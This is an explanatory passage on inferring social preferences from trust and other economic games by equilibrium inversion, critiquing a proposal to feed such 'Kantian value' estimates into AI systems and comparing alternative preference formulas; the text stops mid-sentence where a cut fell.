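# Estimating social preferences from behavioural experiments to specify values for AI systems

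## The idea of measuring human values in games

Economists measure how much people care about one another by having them play short games for real money, usually with a stranger. Researchers can use the players' choices to estimate their social preferences. A social preference is a concern for other people's outcomes, or for how one treats them, that affects choices alongside one's own gain. Some AI researchers have proposed treating these estimates as measurements of human values and building them into AI systems.

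In one of these games, the first of two strangers can end the game at once, leaving each of them with $10, or let the second decide how to split $40. If he lets her decide, she can repay his trust by taking $25 and giving him $15, or she can keep all $40. They play once and never learn each other's names, so keeping all the money has no later consequences for her.

A second mover who cares only about money keeps the $40, and a first mover who foresees this takes the $10. Many people do otherwise. *Fair and Impartial Spectators in Experimental Economic Behavior* (Smith and Wilson, 2014) combines the results of three studies of this game. Of 98 first movers, 46 passed, and 31 of the 46 second movers then repaid, each giving up $15 so that a stranger would get $15.

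### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory describes such a situation by its players, the strategies available to each, and what each player gets from each combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, so the second mover's strategy is what she will do if her turn comes. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first mover's material payoff, the money he receives, and the second number is hers.

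| | Second mover repays | Second mover keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First mover ends the game | $10, $10 | $10, $10 |
| First mover passes | $15, $25 | $0, $40 |

A player's best response is the strategy that does best for them given what the other player is doing. The first mover's best response is to pass if the other player will repay, since $15 beats $10, and to end the game if the other player will keep the money. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the players care only about money, "end the game" and "keep" form a Nash equilibrium.

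Backward induction reaches the same pair by starting at the last decision. The second mover would take $40 over $25, so the first mover, choosing between $10 and $0, does not pass. Backward induction is slightly stricter than the Nash condition. If the first mover never passes, the second mover loses nothing by planning to repay some of the time. The Nash condition allows that plan as long as she would repay too rarely to make passing better for him. Backward induction rules it out because she would take the $40 if he did pass.

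A mixed strategy gives each action a probability. Players who choose best responses will mix only when they are indifferent between the actions, since otherwise they would take the better one every time. Suppose second movers repay with probability q. Passing then earns the first mover 15q dollars on average and ending the game earns him $10, so he is indifferent when q is two thirds. Researchers often treat the strategy frequency, the share of subjects who chose an action, as if it were such a probability.

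On that reading, the money in the table cannot explain the second movers' choices. Someone who cares only about money is not indifferent between $25 and $40, yet 31 second movers took one and 15 took the other. Either some of them cared about something besides the money, or some did not choose their best response.

The first possibility is compatible with people being rational. In game theory, utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much a player prefers them, for whatever reason. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) points out that the theory does not specify how money translates into utility, and that a player who gives up money to benefit someone else can be perfectly rational. The selfish prediction therefore assumes both that people choose what they prefer and that they prefer more money for themselves. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) represents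 the difference by changing the utility function. A selfish player i has utility Uᵢ(πᵢ), which depends only on that player's own material payoff πᵢ. A player with a social preference has utility Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ), which the other player's payoff πⱼ can also raise or lower.

### The standard games

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from a handful of games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but dictators in experiments give around 20% on average, according to Fehr and Charness. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. A selfish recipient would accept any positive offer, but many people reject lopsided ones, and recipients end up with roughly 40% of the money.

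The trust game usually offers more choices than the version above. The first mover sends as much of his money as he likes, the experimenter multiplies it (often by three), and the second mover returns as much as she likes. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount people sent depended on procedural details, such as whether their partner was simulated.

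In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares equally. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each member earns most by contributing nothing. The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict with two players and two actions. In Thielmann and colleagues' example, two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the other with 1. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would earn more if they both cooperated.

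Experimenters like these games because the money-maximising choice is easy to see, and because a single anonymous round removes the hope of a later reward. Fehr and Charness conclude from these games and much later work that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference, but they also call the standard games a poor tool for identifying those preferences precisely. A single number for "altruism" cannot fit behaviour across the games. Giving in the dictator game suggests that people value a stranger's payoff, but rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game destroys a stranger's payoff, at a cost to the responder. When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, they accept splits that a lone responder would often refuse.

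### A proposal to give the number to a machine

Wang, Wan and Wang (2018), in *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI*, proposed using data of this sort to build ethical AI. The proposal, first circulated in 2017, was a response to the P7000 series, a set of standards for ethical AI that the engineers' association IEEE was then drafting. P7000 drew on Value Sensitive Design, an approach that builds ethical considerations into a technology during its design. Wang and colleagues thought such methods were too loose, objecting that they work inductively and can produce rules that conflict or leave gaps. They wanted something that engineers could compute and experimenters could test.

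They define human value as whatever drives people's decisions away from fully rational play. They call rational play "Utilitarian", by which they mean maximising one's own payoff. This is confusing, because in ethics a utilitarian wants the greatest total well-being for everyone. They call the departure from rational play the "Kantian value", K, after the idea that an action can be right in itself. In practice, K is an action bonus, a fixed amount added to the payoff of an action that someone holds to be right.

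They explain it with a robot and a person who meet on a bridge too narrow for both. Each can wait or pass. If one waits and the other passes, the one who waits loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both wait, each loses 1, and if both pass, each loses 2. If modesty is right, this can be represented by adding K to the robot's payoff for waiting. Waiting is an absolute duty if K is infinite, but a large enough gain can outweigh it if K is finite. In this game, the robot always gets K − 1 by waiting and at most 1 by passing, so waiting is the better choice whenever K is above 2.

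The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise, and there a smaller bonus changes how often the person waits. With no bonus, each player waits one time in three. Let p be the probability that the person waits. The robot is indifferent when K − 1 = 3p − 2, or p = (1 + K)/3, so a bonus of half a point raises the person's rate of waiting to one half. The robot still waits one time in three, because its rate has to keep the person indifferent and the person's payoffs have not changed. Since how often one player chooses an action in a mixed equilibrium depends on the other player's values, a researcher inferring values from frequencies has to use each player's frequency to estimate the other's values.

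Wang and colleagues work backwards from Smith and Wilson's figures for the trust game. They assume the figures are a Nash equilibrium and solve for the bonuses that would make them one, about $0 for the first mover and about $7 for the second. Numbers like these could then keep a machine from being too hard on people in situations where each side pursues its own interest. The proposal's examples include a trading algorithm and a robot petrol station in a price war. Wang and colleagues describe their approach as the first to use quantitative measurements of human value from experiments as a controlling parameter for AI. The novelty is in applying such numbers to AI, because economists had been expressing social preferences as numerical weights since the 1990s. The proposal cites some of that work.

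The definition matters more than the claim to be first. If human value is everything that makes people's play differ from selfish play, it includes generosity and a sense of obligation, but also misread instructions, careless choices, mistaken guesses about the other player and the wish to look good in front of the experimenter. Wang and colleagues know that there are rival explanations but set them aside, writing that "here we just need to take the value out numerically". This makes the calculation easy but leaves open whether the result should be called a value.

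The standard that IEEE (2021) eventually published, IEEE 7000-2021, took a different approach. It sets out a process by which an organisation asks its stakeholders what they value, ranks the answers and traces them through the design of a system. According to the description of the international edition from ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness. An engineer who follows it has a procedure for arriving at ethical requirements but would need another source for any numerical estimate.

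### Predicting, learning and deciding

Someone might want a figure like the $7 for quite different reasons, and the evidence that would justify it differs accordingly.

The most modest aim is to predict what people will do. For this, the estimate has to forecast choices that the researcher did not use to calculate it, ideally in games with different payoffs. If it does this well, it can reflect a mixture of kindness and confusion, and it need not correspond to anything in people's minds.

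Learning what people value is harder. Alignment researchers have been interested in using behavioural data for this. In *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) asked for records of at least a thousand people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple circumstances, to help deduce human preferences, and the ultimatum game was among the suggestions. The people who collect game data disagree about whether it can be used this way. Thielmann and colleagues hold that a choice in an economic game expresses a preference, and that how the preference comes about is a separate issue. Smith and Wilson take the opposing view that "we cannot infer utility from decision choice". They argue that people follow rules of conduct that depend on the circumstances, and that economists who add a term to the utility function after seeing the results have only redescribed those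 results.

An experiment they report gives the objection some force. The first mover could end the game with $20 for each player, or pass. The second mover then chose between $25 each and a split of $30 for herself and $15 for him. When passing was voluntary, 65% of second movers chose the equal split. When the rules forced the first mover to pass, 33% did. The second mover faced the same two outcomes both times, so neither a fixed bonus for the equal split nor a fixed weight on the other player's money can explain both figures. One can still infer something about what people value here (they seem to be responding to a kindness), but only because the experimenters varied the circumstances, since a fixed bonus would have fitted the results of either version alone.

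How a machine should act is a separate question that more data will not settle, as the bridge example shows. Wang and colleagues consider a robot that puts the person's payoff first, and this robot waits. A robot that maximises the sum of the two payoffs, which is much closer to what an ethicist would call utilitarian, has no single best action, because the total is the same whichever of them goes first. A robot that counts the person's payoff somewhat more heavily than its own also waits, but someone has to choose the weight. Experiments might reveal how much weight people give to each other's payoffs. But the claim that a machine should use the same weight is a moral one and needs its own argument, especially since a third of the second movers in the trust game kept everything.

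All three aims require much the same work, though in different amounts. The researcher starts with data, including a record of what the players knew and what was at stake. The next step is to choose a form for the utility, since a bonus on an action and a weight on another person's money can fit the same choice frequencies. The researcher also needs an error model to separate preferences from mistakes, and has to account for beliefs, because a first mover who passes may be generous or may just expect to get his money back. The researcher then checks whether the method recovers the right answer where the true payoffs are known, and whether the estimate holds in other games and at later times. If the estimate still seems trustworthy, the remaining steps are to decide whose preferences it should represent, write it into a machine's objective, and test what the machine does.

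## Calculating a value from a trust game

Equilibrium inversion means working backwards from choice frequencies to values, as Wang and colleagues did. It uses the indifference condition for mixed strategies, under which a player who mixes between two actions must value them equally. If one action pays more money on average, something other than money must make up the difference, and that difference is the estimate.

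### The two equations

The first mover gets the bonus K₁ whenever he passes, and the second mover gets K₂ whenever her strategy is to repay. Let p be the share of first movers who pass and q the share of second movers who repay. Adding the bonuses to the money payoffs gives this table, with the first mover's payoff first in each cell.

| | Second mover repays (q) | Second mover keeps (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
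| First mover ends the game (1 − p) | 10, 10 + K₂ | 10, 10 |
| First mover passes (p) | 15 + K₁, 25 + K₂ | K₁, 40 |

Ending the game is worth 10 to the first mover. Passing is worth q(15 + K₁) + (1 − q)K₁, which simplifies to 15q + K₁. He is indifferent when the two are equal:

K₁ = 10 − 15q

For the second mover, repaying is worth p(25 + K₂) + (1 − p)(10 + K₂), or 10 + 15p + K₂. Keeping is worth 40p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 30p. She is indifferent when

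K₂ = 15p

In the pooled data, 46 of 98 first movers passed and 31 of 46 second movers repaid, so p is 0.469 and q is 0.674. K₁ is therefore −$0.11 and K₂ is $7.04, which appear in the proposal as "about $0" and "about $7". Wang and colleagues label both results K₁, but the $7 is clearly K₂. They also report the frequencies as 0.45 and 0.66, slightly below what the counts give. Using those frequencies changes the results only slightly, to $0.10 for K₁ and $6.75 for K₂.

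The first mover's bonus comes out near zero because passing and stopping paid almost the same. With 67% of second movers repaying, a first mover who passed earned $10.11 on average, against $10 for stopping, which left almost nothing for a bonus to explain.

### Why the method gives a single number

Computer scientists call the general problem of inferring payoffs from behaviour inverse game theory. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an exact equilibrium implies about the players' payoffs. All the actions that a player uses must have the same expected payoff, and an action that the player never uses must not have a higher one. These conditions rule out some payoffs but still allow a great many, including a payoff of zero for every outcome, which is compatible with any behaviour.

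In a two-by-two game each player has four payoffs, but a player's mixing gives only one equation relating them. Wang and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming that utility equals money except for one bonus per player, which leaves one unknown for each equation. Identification, meaning that unlimited data would single out one value, therefore depends on the assumption about where the bonus goes. A researcher who put the bonus elsewhere in the payoff table could get a different value from the same 98 pairs. Barbara and colleagues prefer to estimate all the payoffs that fit the behaviour and leave the choice among them to a later step, where the assumptions behind it are easier to see.

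They also have to assume that two players follow one fixed pair of strategies and that the researcher sees independent draws of both players' actions. The trust game data instead come from 98 pairs of people who each played once, and the second mover's choice is visible only in the 46 games where she got to make one. Using the frequencies as probabilities treats the 98 pairs as one pair who played 98 times, but a population in which two thirds of second movers always repay and one third never do would produce the same counts.

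### How precise the numbers are

Wang and colleagues give no margin of error. If the choices are independent, the standard error of a proportion q is √(q(1 − q)/n), where n is the number of people who made the choice. For the repayment rate this is √(0.674 × 0.326/46), or 0.069, and multiplying by 15 gives a standard error of about $1.04 for K₁. The same calculation for the 98 first movers gives about $0.76 for K₂. The 95% intervals run from about −$2.10 to $1.90 for K₁ and from about $5.60 to $8.50 for K₂.

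The 98 pairs come from three experiments with the same payoffs. Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith published the first in 2000. Cox and Deck repeated that experiment in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives* (2005) because its high repayment rate rested on only twelve second movers. About half the pairs come from Gillies and Rigdon's *Epistemic Conditions and Social Preferences in Trust Games* (2008). None of these researchers calculated K₁ or K₂, but putting their published counts into the two equations shows how much the estimates vary.

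| Experiment | Passed | Repaid | K₁ | K₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and Smith | 12 of 24 | 9 of 12 | −$1.25 | $7.50 |
| Cox and Deck's replication | 13 of 24 | 8 of 13 | $0.77 | $8.13 |
| Gillies and Rigdon | 21 of 50 | 14 of 21 | $0.00 | $6.30 |
| All three | 46 of 98 | 31 of 46 | −$0.11 | $7.04 |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce in samples of this size. Halving the standard error requires four times as many subjects. Reducing the standard error of K₁ to 50 cents would require about 200 second movers with a decision to make, or about 420 pairs if first movers kept passing at the same rate.

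Sampling error is the least serious problem. A standard error describes how far the estimate might move if the experimenters drew new subjects and applied the same equations. If the equations are wrong, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

### A bonus for doing nothing

One fault is in the top row of the table with the bonuses. When the first mover ends the game, the second mover gets 10 + K₂ if she had planned to repay, even though she has not done anything. A second mover with this plan would collect the bonus in all 98 games but give up $15 in only 46 of them. The $7 comes from multiplying $15 by the 47% chance that she has to give it up.

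The second movers in the data were in a different position. They already knew that the first mover had passed when they chose between $25 and $40. At that point the first mover's probability of passing is irrelevant, and a second mover is indifferent when 25 + K₂ = 40. The bonus has to be $15. Correcting the table gives the same answer. If K₂ appears only in the cell where she actually repays, the condition is

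p(25 + K₂) + 10(1 − p) = 40p + 10(1 − p)

and p cancels, so K₂ is $15 for any p above zero.

The mistake would seriously affect a machine built with the published figure. In the second mover's place, a machine with a bonus of $7 would compare $25 + $7 = $32 with $40 and keep the money every time, even though two thirds of the people in the data repaid.

The corrected figure of $15 is just the cost of repaying, so anyone could read it off the payoffs without running the experiment. The equilibrium assumption gives $15 for any mixture of choices, whether 1 of the 46 second movers repaid or 45 did. This is because if everyone had the same bonus of $14.99, nobody would repay, and at $15.01 everybody would.

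The equilibrium assumption also makes the result very sensitive to rare choices. If all 46 had repaid, the conclusion would be that K₂ is at least $15, possibly much more. If just one person had kept the money, the assumption would imply that K₂ is exactly $15. Barbara and colleagues prove more generally that, with exact equilibria, a researcher cannot reliably recover the set of possible payoffs from any fixed number of observations unless every action the players use has some minimum probability. With any realistic sample, the researcher cannot distinguish an action taken once in a million rounds, which implies an equality, from one never taken, which implies only an inequality.

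The counts do support a weaker claim, which doesn't assume equilibrium. About two thirds of the second movers acted as if repaying was worth at least $15 to them, and a third acted as if it was worth at most $15.

There is a case for attaching the bonus to a plan, since a person might value being someone who would repay, whether or not the occasion arises. Some experiments do ask for plans. In the strategy method, the second mover commits herself before she knows what the first mover has done, and her choice counts only if he passes. Gillies and Rigdon ran the same trust game with second movers choosing either in advance or afterwards, which traditional game theory treats as equivalent. Of those who committed in advance, 20 of 43 (47%) chose to repay, compared with 14 of 21 (67%) of those who chose after the first mover had passed.

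Gillies and Rigdon report that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0098). An ordinary two-sample test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the evidence from this experiment is weaker than they report, although they cite another trust experiment with the same pattern. In any case, the 31 repayments used to calculate the $7 were not committed to in advance.

In the strategy method, first movers passed 19 times out of 43. With these counts, the original equations give a second movers' bonus, K₂, of $6.63. This is slightly more than the $6.30 from Gillies and Rigdon's other group, even though second movers were less willing to repay in the strategy method. The first movers' bonus changed more, rising from zero to about $3.

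### The wrong player's value

The cause is the same cross-dependence as in the bridge game. K₁ depends only on how often second movers repay, and K₂ depends only on how often first movers pass. Correcting the second mover's payoffs removes p from her equation, but K₁ still depends entirely on what other people did.

An experiment by Cox and Deck gives a cleaner test, because they changed something that affected one side much more than the other. In the usual procedure, which McCabe and Smith had used, subjects are anonymous to each other, but the experimenter calls them up by name to pay them and so knows what each of them did. Cox and Deck kept the game and the payoffs the same but made subjects anonymous to the experimenters too. Subjects took sealed envelopes containing keys, made their choices on a computer after the experimenters had left the room, and later collected their money from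 coded mailboxes, so nobody could connect a choice to a person.

First movers passed just as often as before, but second movers kept the money much more often. The fall in repayment is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The counts come from Cox and Deck, and the top row includes McCabe and Smith's subjects. The bonuses come from putting those counts into the original equations.

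| Who could know what a subject chose | Passed | Repaid | K₁ | K₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 25 of 48 | 17 of 25 | −$0.20 | $7.81 |
| Nobody else | 14 of 27 | 4 of 14 | $5.71 | $7.78 |

K₂ is supposed to measure the second movers' attachment to repaying, but when their repayment rate fell from 68% to 29%, K₂ changed by only three cents. K₁ rose by almost $6, although the first movers had not changed their behaviour. The size of this rise is uncertain (its standard error is about $2.30) because the anonymous group had only 14 second movers, but it is clear that K₁, not K₂, responds to the repayment rate.

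Cox and Deck ran two further treatments in which subjects faced the second mover's choice without any first mover, so there was no act of trust to repay. Eight of 24 gave up the extra money when the experimenter could see what they did, and 10 of 30 did so in a fully anonymous version with half the stakes, which is about a third in each case. Repayment in the trust game was well above a third under ordinary anonymity and slightly below it under full anonymity. Cox and Deck conclude that people's readiness to return a kindness was not an internalised norm here, and that it depended on someone knowing what they did. (The fully anonymous sessions also tended to have more people in them, and Cox and Deck did not separate the effect of anonymity from that of session size.) If this is right, many of the repayments came from a motive that full anonymity removed, and the estimate of K₂ does not show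 this.

If only 29% of second movers repay, first movers earn $4.29 on average by passing and $10 by stopping. The $5.71 they give up by passing could be the value they attach to trusting if they knew the repayment rate, as an equilibrium analysis assumes. But they played once and had no way to learn it. Smith and Wilson list as an unresolved question why first movers do not anticipate the drop in repayment, and suggest that the effect of anonymity on someone else's sense of praise and blame may be hard to foresee. If the first movers expected the 68% repayment rate that was normal under the other procedure, they needed no bonus for trusting in either condition, and the $5.71 that the equation gives as a value is the result of their mistaken forecast.

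There is some direct evidence that expectations mattered. In another of Cox and Deck's treatments, again with half the stakes, subjects chose between $5 for each player and $20 for the other person with nothing for themselves. Only 2 of 30 gave up their $5. In the trust game with the same stakes, where the other person could send something back, 17 of 30 passed. The comparison shows that few first movers would have passed without some hope of getting money back. They may still have had a motive equivalent to a bonus of less than $5 for passing, since that is compatible with both results.

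Even people with correct expectations may not use them in the way the equation requires. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, build on research suggesting that people discount or neglect the chance of repayment when they decide whether to trust. In their own studies, expectations influenced trust more when people were given them as objective probabilities, particularly precise ones. The subjects in the trust games received no such probabilities.

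### When indifference is a fair assumption

Experimenters can test whether changing people's own payoffs leaves their choices unchanged, as the robot's bonus did on the bridge. They usually use matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. They make the game asymmetric by greatly increasing the matching player's payoff for one of the two matches. In equilibrium, this player should still choose each action half the time.

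People who play once choose the action with the large payoff far more often than the mixed equilibrium's prediction of half the time. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) describes an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt in which 96% chose that action. When people played repeatedly in other experiments, the figure was between 59% and 64%, much closer to half but still above it. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, likewise report that choice frequencies in two-by-two games differ systematically from the mixed equilibrium.

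The Chinese experiment is the most favourable to the theory. Students at Tsinghua University played the asymmetric games for 50 rounds and could see their previous results. In the version with the larger asymmetry, the players with the unequal payoffs came within three percentage points of the predicted 50%. They were already fairly close after two rounds, so knowing that they would play many times may have helped them as much as experience did. Their opponents were further from the prediction. In one session they chose an action 71% of the time when the equilibrium rate was 87.5%, although they moved towards it by about a quarter of a percentage point per round.

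How experimenters match subjects also matters. Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, found that the Nash frequencies predicted behaviour relatively well when each subject played against the population average. Subjects then don't have to guess what one particular stranger will do, and the indifference equations also use the average.

So indifference is a reasonable approximation for people who choose at the same time, play many rounds, and can see how often the other side takes each action. A researcher might defend it for drivers who meet at the same junction every day, or for firms that set prices every week. It is hard to defend for two strangers who play a trust game once, especially for the second mover. She already knows what the first mover did, so she is choosing between two known sums of money and has no strategic reason to be indifferent.

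Before solving any equation, a researcher should find out what each subject knew when choosing. If the subject had already seen the other player's move, the relevant payoffs are those still available, and the bonus applies only to an action the subject can take. If the subject had to guess the move, the researcher needs to know the guess. Some experimenters ask subjects for it, and in a repeated game the history of play may be a tolerable substitute.

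Working out what a player with the estimated bonus would do at each decision in the game is also a useful check. It takes a minute and would have exposed the mistaken $7 estimate. If nobody recorded the first movers' guesses about repayment, K₁ should be reported as a range. A first mover who expects a 30% chance of repayment needs a bonus of $5.50 to be indifferent, and one who expects 70% needs −$0.50.

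## Choosing a formula for the social preference

The corrected bonus of $15 treats the act of repaying as worth that much to the second movers who repaid. Most economists would instead describe how these people value the two players' final amounts of money, and several formulas can do this. Each formula derives a different number from the same choice. Two machines with different formulas can therefore make the same choice about repaying in this game but different choices when the payoffs change.

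### One choice in four formulas

In the table, πᵢ is the second mover's payoff and πⱼ is the first mover's. Repaying gives πᵢ = 25 and πⱼ = 15, and keeping gives πᵢ = 40 and πⱼ = 0.

| Preference | Utility | She repays if |
|---|---|---|
| Action bonus | πᵢ + K for repaying, πᵢ for keeping | K is at least 15 |
| Altruism | πᵢ + aπⱼ | a is at least 1 |
| Envy and guilt (Fehr–Schmidt) | πᵢ − α·max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − β·max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0) | β is at least 0.5 |
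| Total and worst-off (Charness–Rabin) | (1 − c)πᵢ + c[d·min(πᵢ, πⱼ) + (1 − d)(πᵢ + πⱼ)] | c is at least 1/(1 + d) |

The altruism weight a is how much she values a dollar for the other person, measured in her own dollars. Repaying moves $15 from her to him, so she does it only if a is at least 1. This is a demanding standard, since someone who would give up $15 so that a stranger could have $40 needs a weight of only 0.375.

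Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the envy and guilt formula in 1999. The envy weight α applies when she has less than the other player, and the guilt weight β when she has more. Here she is ahead whatever she does, so α drops out and she compares 25 − 10β with 40 − 40β. These are equal when β is 0.5. For someone who is ahead, the formula rearranges to (1 − β)πᵢ + βπⱼ, so a β of 0.5 puts equal weight on both payoffs, just as an altruism weight of 1 does. The two preferences differ once she falls behind, because an altruist still wants the other person to have more and an envious person wants him to have less. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen, Alger and Weibull, 2019) uses a general formula that covers both cases, with altruism as the special case α = −β.

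The last row is a preference that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2002, in the form that *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) gives. The weight c is how much she cares about a social goal, and d divides that goal between the worse-off player's payoff and the total payoff. The total is $40 whether she repays or not, so only concern for the worse-off player gives her a reason to repay. If the social goal includes only the worse-off player's payoff, c has to be at least 0.5 for her to repay. If it includes only the total, c has to be 1, and she is then indifferent between repaying and not repaying.

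Charness and Rabin also allow for reciprocity. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' version, this is a further penalty for being behind someone who has misbehaved, meaning someone who has ruled out the outcome with the largest total. The penalty is zero when the first mover passes, because passing keeps that outcome available and the second mover is ahead. Smith and Wilson report an experiment that compared voluntary with forced passes, and the penalty is zero in both versions. It therefore cannot explain why second movers chose the equal split more often after a voluntary pass. Explaining that requires a term for rewarding kindness.

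### What if everyone did the same?

Wang and colleagues called their action bonus the "Kantian value", but another formula is closer to Kant's test of asking whether everyone could act in the same way. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced it in 2013 under the name homo moralis. If x is a player's own strategy and y is the other player's, the utility is

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The first part is the payoff the player expects. The second is the payoff she would get if the other player used her strategy too. The universalisation weight κ runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a player who considers only what would happen if everyone acted as she does.

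The trust game has two different roles, so "the same strategy" has to cover both. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore make each player equally likely to move first or second. Suppose the second mover would have passed if she had moved first. If everyone passed and repaid, a player would get $15 as first mover and $25 as second mover, or $20 on average. If everyone passed and kept the money, the payoffs would be $0 and $40, which also average $20. The universalisation term is therefore the same whether she repays or keeps the money. Repaying still costs her $15 of her actual payoff, so she keeps the money for any κ below 1.

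The first mover's choice is different, because people would average $20 if every first mover passed and $10 if every first mover stopped. A first mover with κ above one third would pass even if he were certain that his partner would keep everything. The same person would keep everything when he moved second.

So the $7, or the corrected $15, does not measure Kantian morality in this sense. The bonus K represents someone's conclusion that repaying is right, while the universalisation weight comes with a test for deciding what is right. With these payoffs, that test does not favour repaying.

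This result assumes that people value every dollar equally. Economists represent risk aversion by making each extra dollar worth less than the one before. The second mover faces no risk in her actual choice, but the universalisation term has her consider both roles, and an even chance of $15 or $25 is then better than an even chance of nothing or $40. Let v(m) be the value of m dollars. If she would have passed herself and takes her partner's pass as certain, she repays when

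κ ≥ [v(40) − v(25)] / [v(15) − v(0)]

With v(m) = m, the threshold for κ is 1. If value rises with the square root of money, the threshold is 0.34. Van Leeuwen and colleagues use a standard family of curves in which a number r measures risk aversion, and they estimate r at 0.88 when they treat their subjects as a single person. At that value, the threshold falls to 0.06.

Most of this drop comes from assuming that a player who gets $0 in the game has no money. If the second mover also counts $100 that she already has, the threshold at r = 0.88 goes back up to 0.83. Whether a given κ implies repaying can therefore depend on which money we assume people have in mind.

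Guilt estimates are sensitive to risk aversion too. A proposer in an ultimatum game might offer an equal split because she dislikes being ahead or because she fears rejection, and a researcher who assumes risk neutrality will mistake some of that fear for guilt. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' data, the estimate of β for the average subject is 0.25 under risk neutrality and 0.03 when they allow for risk aversion.

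### Why dictator games cannot separate altruism from universalisation

Van Leeuwen and colleagues prove that a dictator game cannot distinguish an altruist from a moralist. The game seems well suited to measuring these weights in other respects, since the recipient does nothing and the dictator doesn't have to guess how the recipient will act.

Suppose a dictator has w dollars and gives away x, which the experimenter multiplies by m before passing it on. Each player has an even chance of being the dictator, and the other player would give y. Leaving out the factor of one half for the roles, the altruist's utility is

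(w − x + my) + a(mx + w − y)

One more dollar given changes this by am − 1. The moralist's utility is

(1 − κ)(w − x + my) + κ(w − x + mx)

Giving one more dollar changes this by κm − 1. If money has constant value, the altruist gives everything when a is above 1/m and the moralist gives everything when κ is above 1/m. Below the threshold, each gives nothing.

Varying the multiplier m does not show which kind of weight a person has. Someone who gives when m is 3 but not when m is 2 has a weight between a third and a half, but that weight could be on the other person's money or on what would happen if everyone gave. Once the first mover in the trust game has passed, the second mover is in effect a dictator with a multiplier of 1, which is why both a and κ had to reach 1 before she would repay.

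Games in which both players act can separate the two motives, but the trust game with $40 at stake is not one of them. If a first mover expects a share q of second movers to repay, the altruist passes when

15q − 10 + a(30 − 15q) ≥ 0

The moralist's condition is the same, with κ in place of a. With these payoffs, a researcher could not tell a risk-neutral altruist from a risk-neutral moralist, even after seeing every subject play both roles and knowing their beliefs. This is again because repaying leaves the total unchanged.

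One of van Leeuwen and colleagues' trust games avoids this problem. If the first mover does not invest, each player gets 30 points. If he invests and the second mover gives back, each gets 70. If she keeps the points instead, he gets 20 and she gets 80. Giving back raises the total from 100 to 140.

A first mover who is sure that his partner will keep may still invest. An altruist does so if his weight on the other player's points is at least 0.2, whatever he would do as second mover. A moralist who would keep as second mover also needs a weight of 0.2, but one who would give back needs only 0.11, because he values what would happen if everyone invested and gave back. A moralist's choice as first mover therefore depends on what he would do as second mover. A researcher can look for this dependence by asking each subject for a decision in both roles, across games with different payoffs.

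The researcher also needs to know what the subject expects. In this game, a completely selfish first mover invests if he thinks there is at least a one in five chance of getting something back. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore asked every subject to predict the other players' choices and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, subjects put the chance of getting something back at 42%, so most of the investing could have been for profit.

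Beliefs can sometimes explain cooperation without any social preference. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people cooperate because they think others might detect an intention to defect, a habit they bring to the laboratory from everyday life. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs $1 and gives the other player $10, suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner plans to cooperate, and a 20% chance that she would notice if he decided to defect and would then defect too. Defecting saves him $1 but costs him $1.20 on average, so he cooperates for purely selfish reasons. This cannot explain why a second mover repays her partner, since he has already moved. Capraro and Halpern's other suggestion, that people worry about their wider social circle finding out, could explain it.

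Van Leeuwen and colleagues used subjects' choices in 18 games and their stated beliefs to test whether universalisation was worth including. They concentrated on 109 subjects whose estimates were not extreme. Adding κ to a formula that already had α and β significantly improved the fit for 21 of them, about as many as when α or β was added last (20 and 26 subjects). On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the best description was plain self-interest for 37 subjects, only universalisation for 23, and only a concern about being ahead for 22. The published version, *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024), sorts the subjects into two or three types and finds that every type combines universalisation with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or of both. Using one formula for everybody will therefore misdescribe many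 subjects.

### A search through 476 formulas

Researchers usually compare a handful of formulas from earlier work. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, generated 476 by switching 14 features on and off, such as altruism, separate weights for envy and guilt, and curvature in the value of money.

Stanley and colleagues fitted these formulas to 6,880 responses from 73 students. In each round, one student chose between two allocations, and the other predicted the choice. Each allocation gave each player 1 to 5 points, so there were 625 possible games. Students met the same partners repeatedly, swapped roles and had eight seconds to respond. Stanley and colleagues ranked the formulas by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a formula fits and adds a penalty for each parameter. A lower score is better, and researchers commonly treat a gap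 of more than 10 as decisive.

The winning formula has seven parameters. For option A, when B is the alternative, it is

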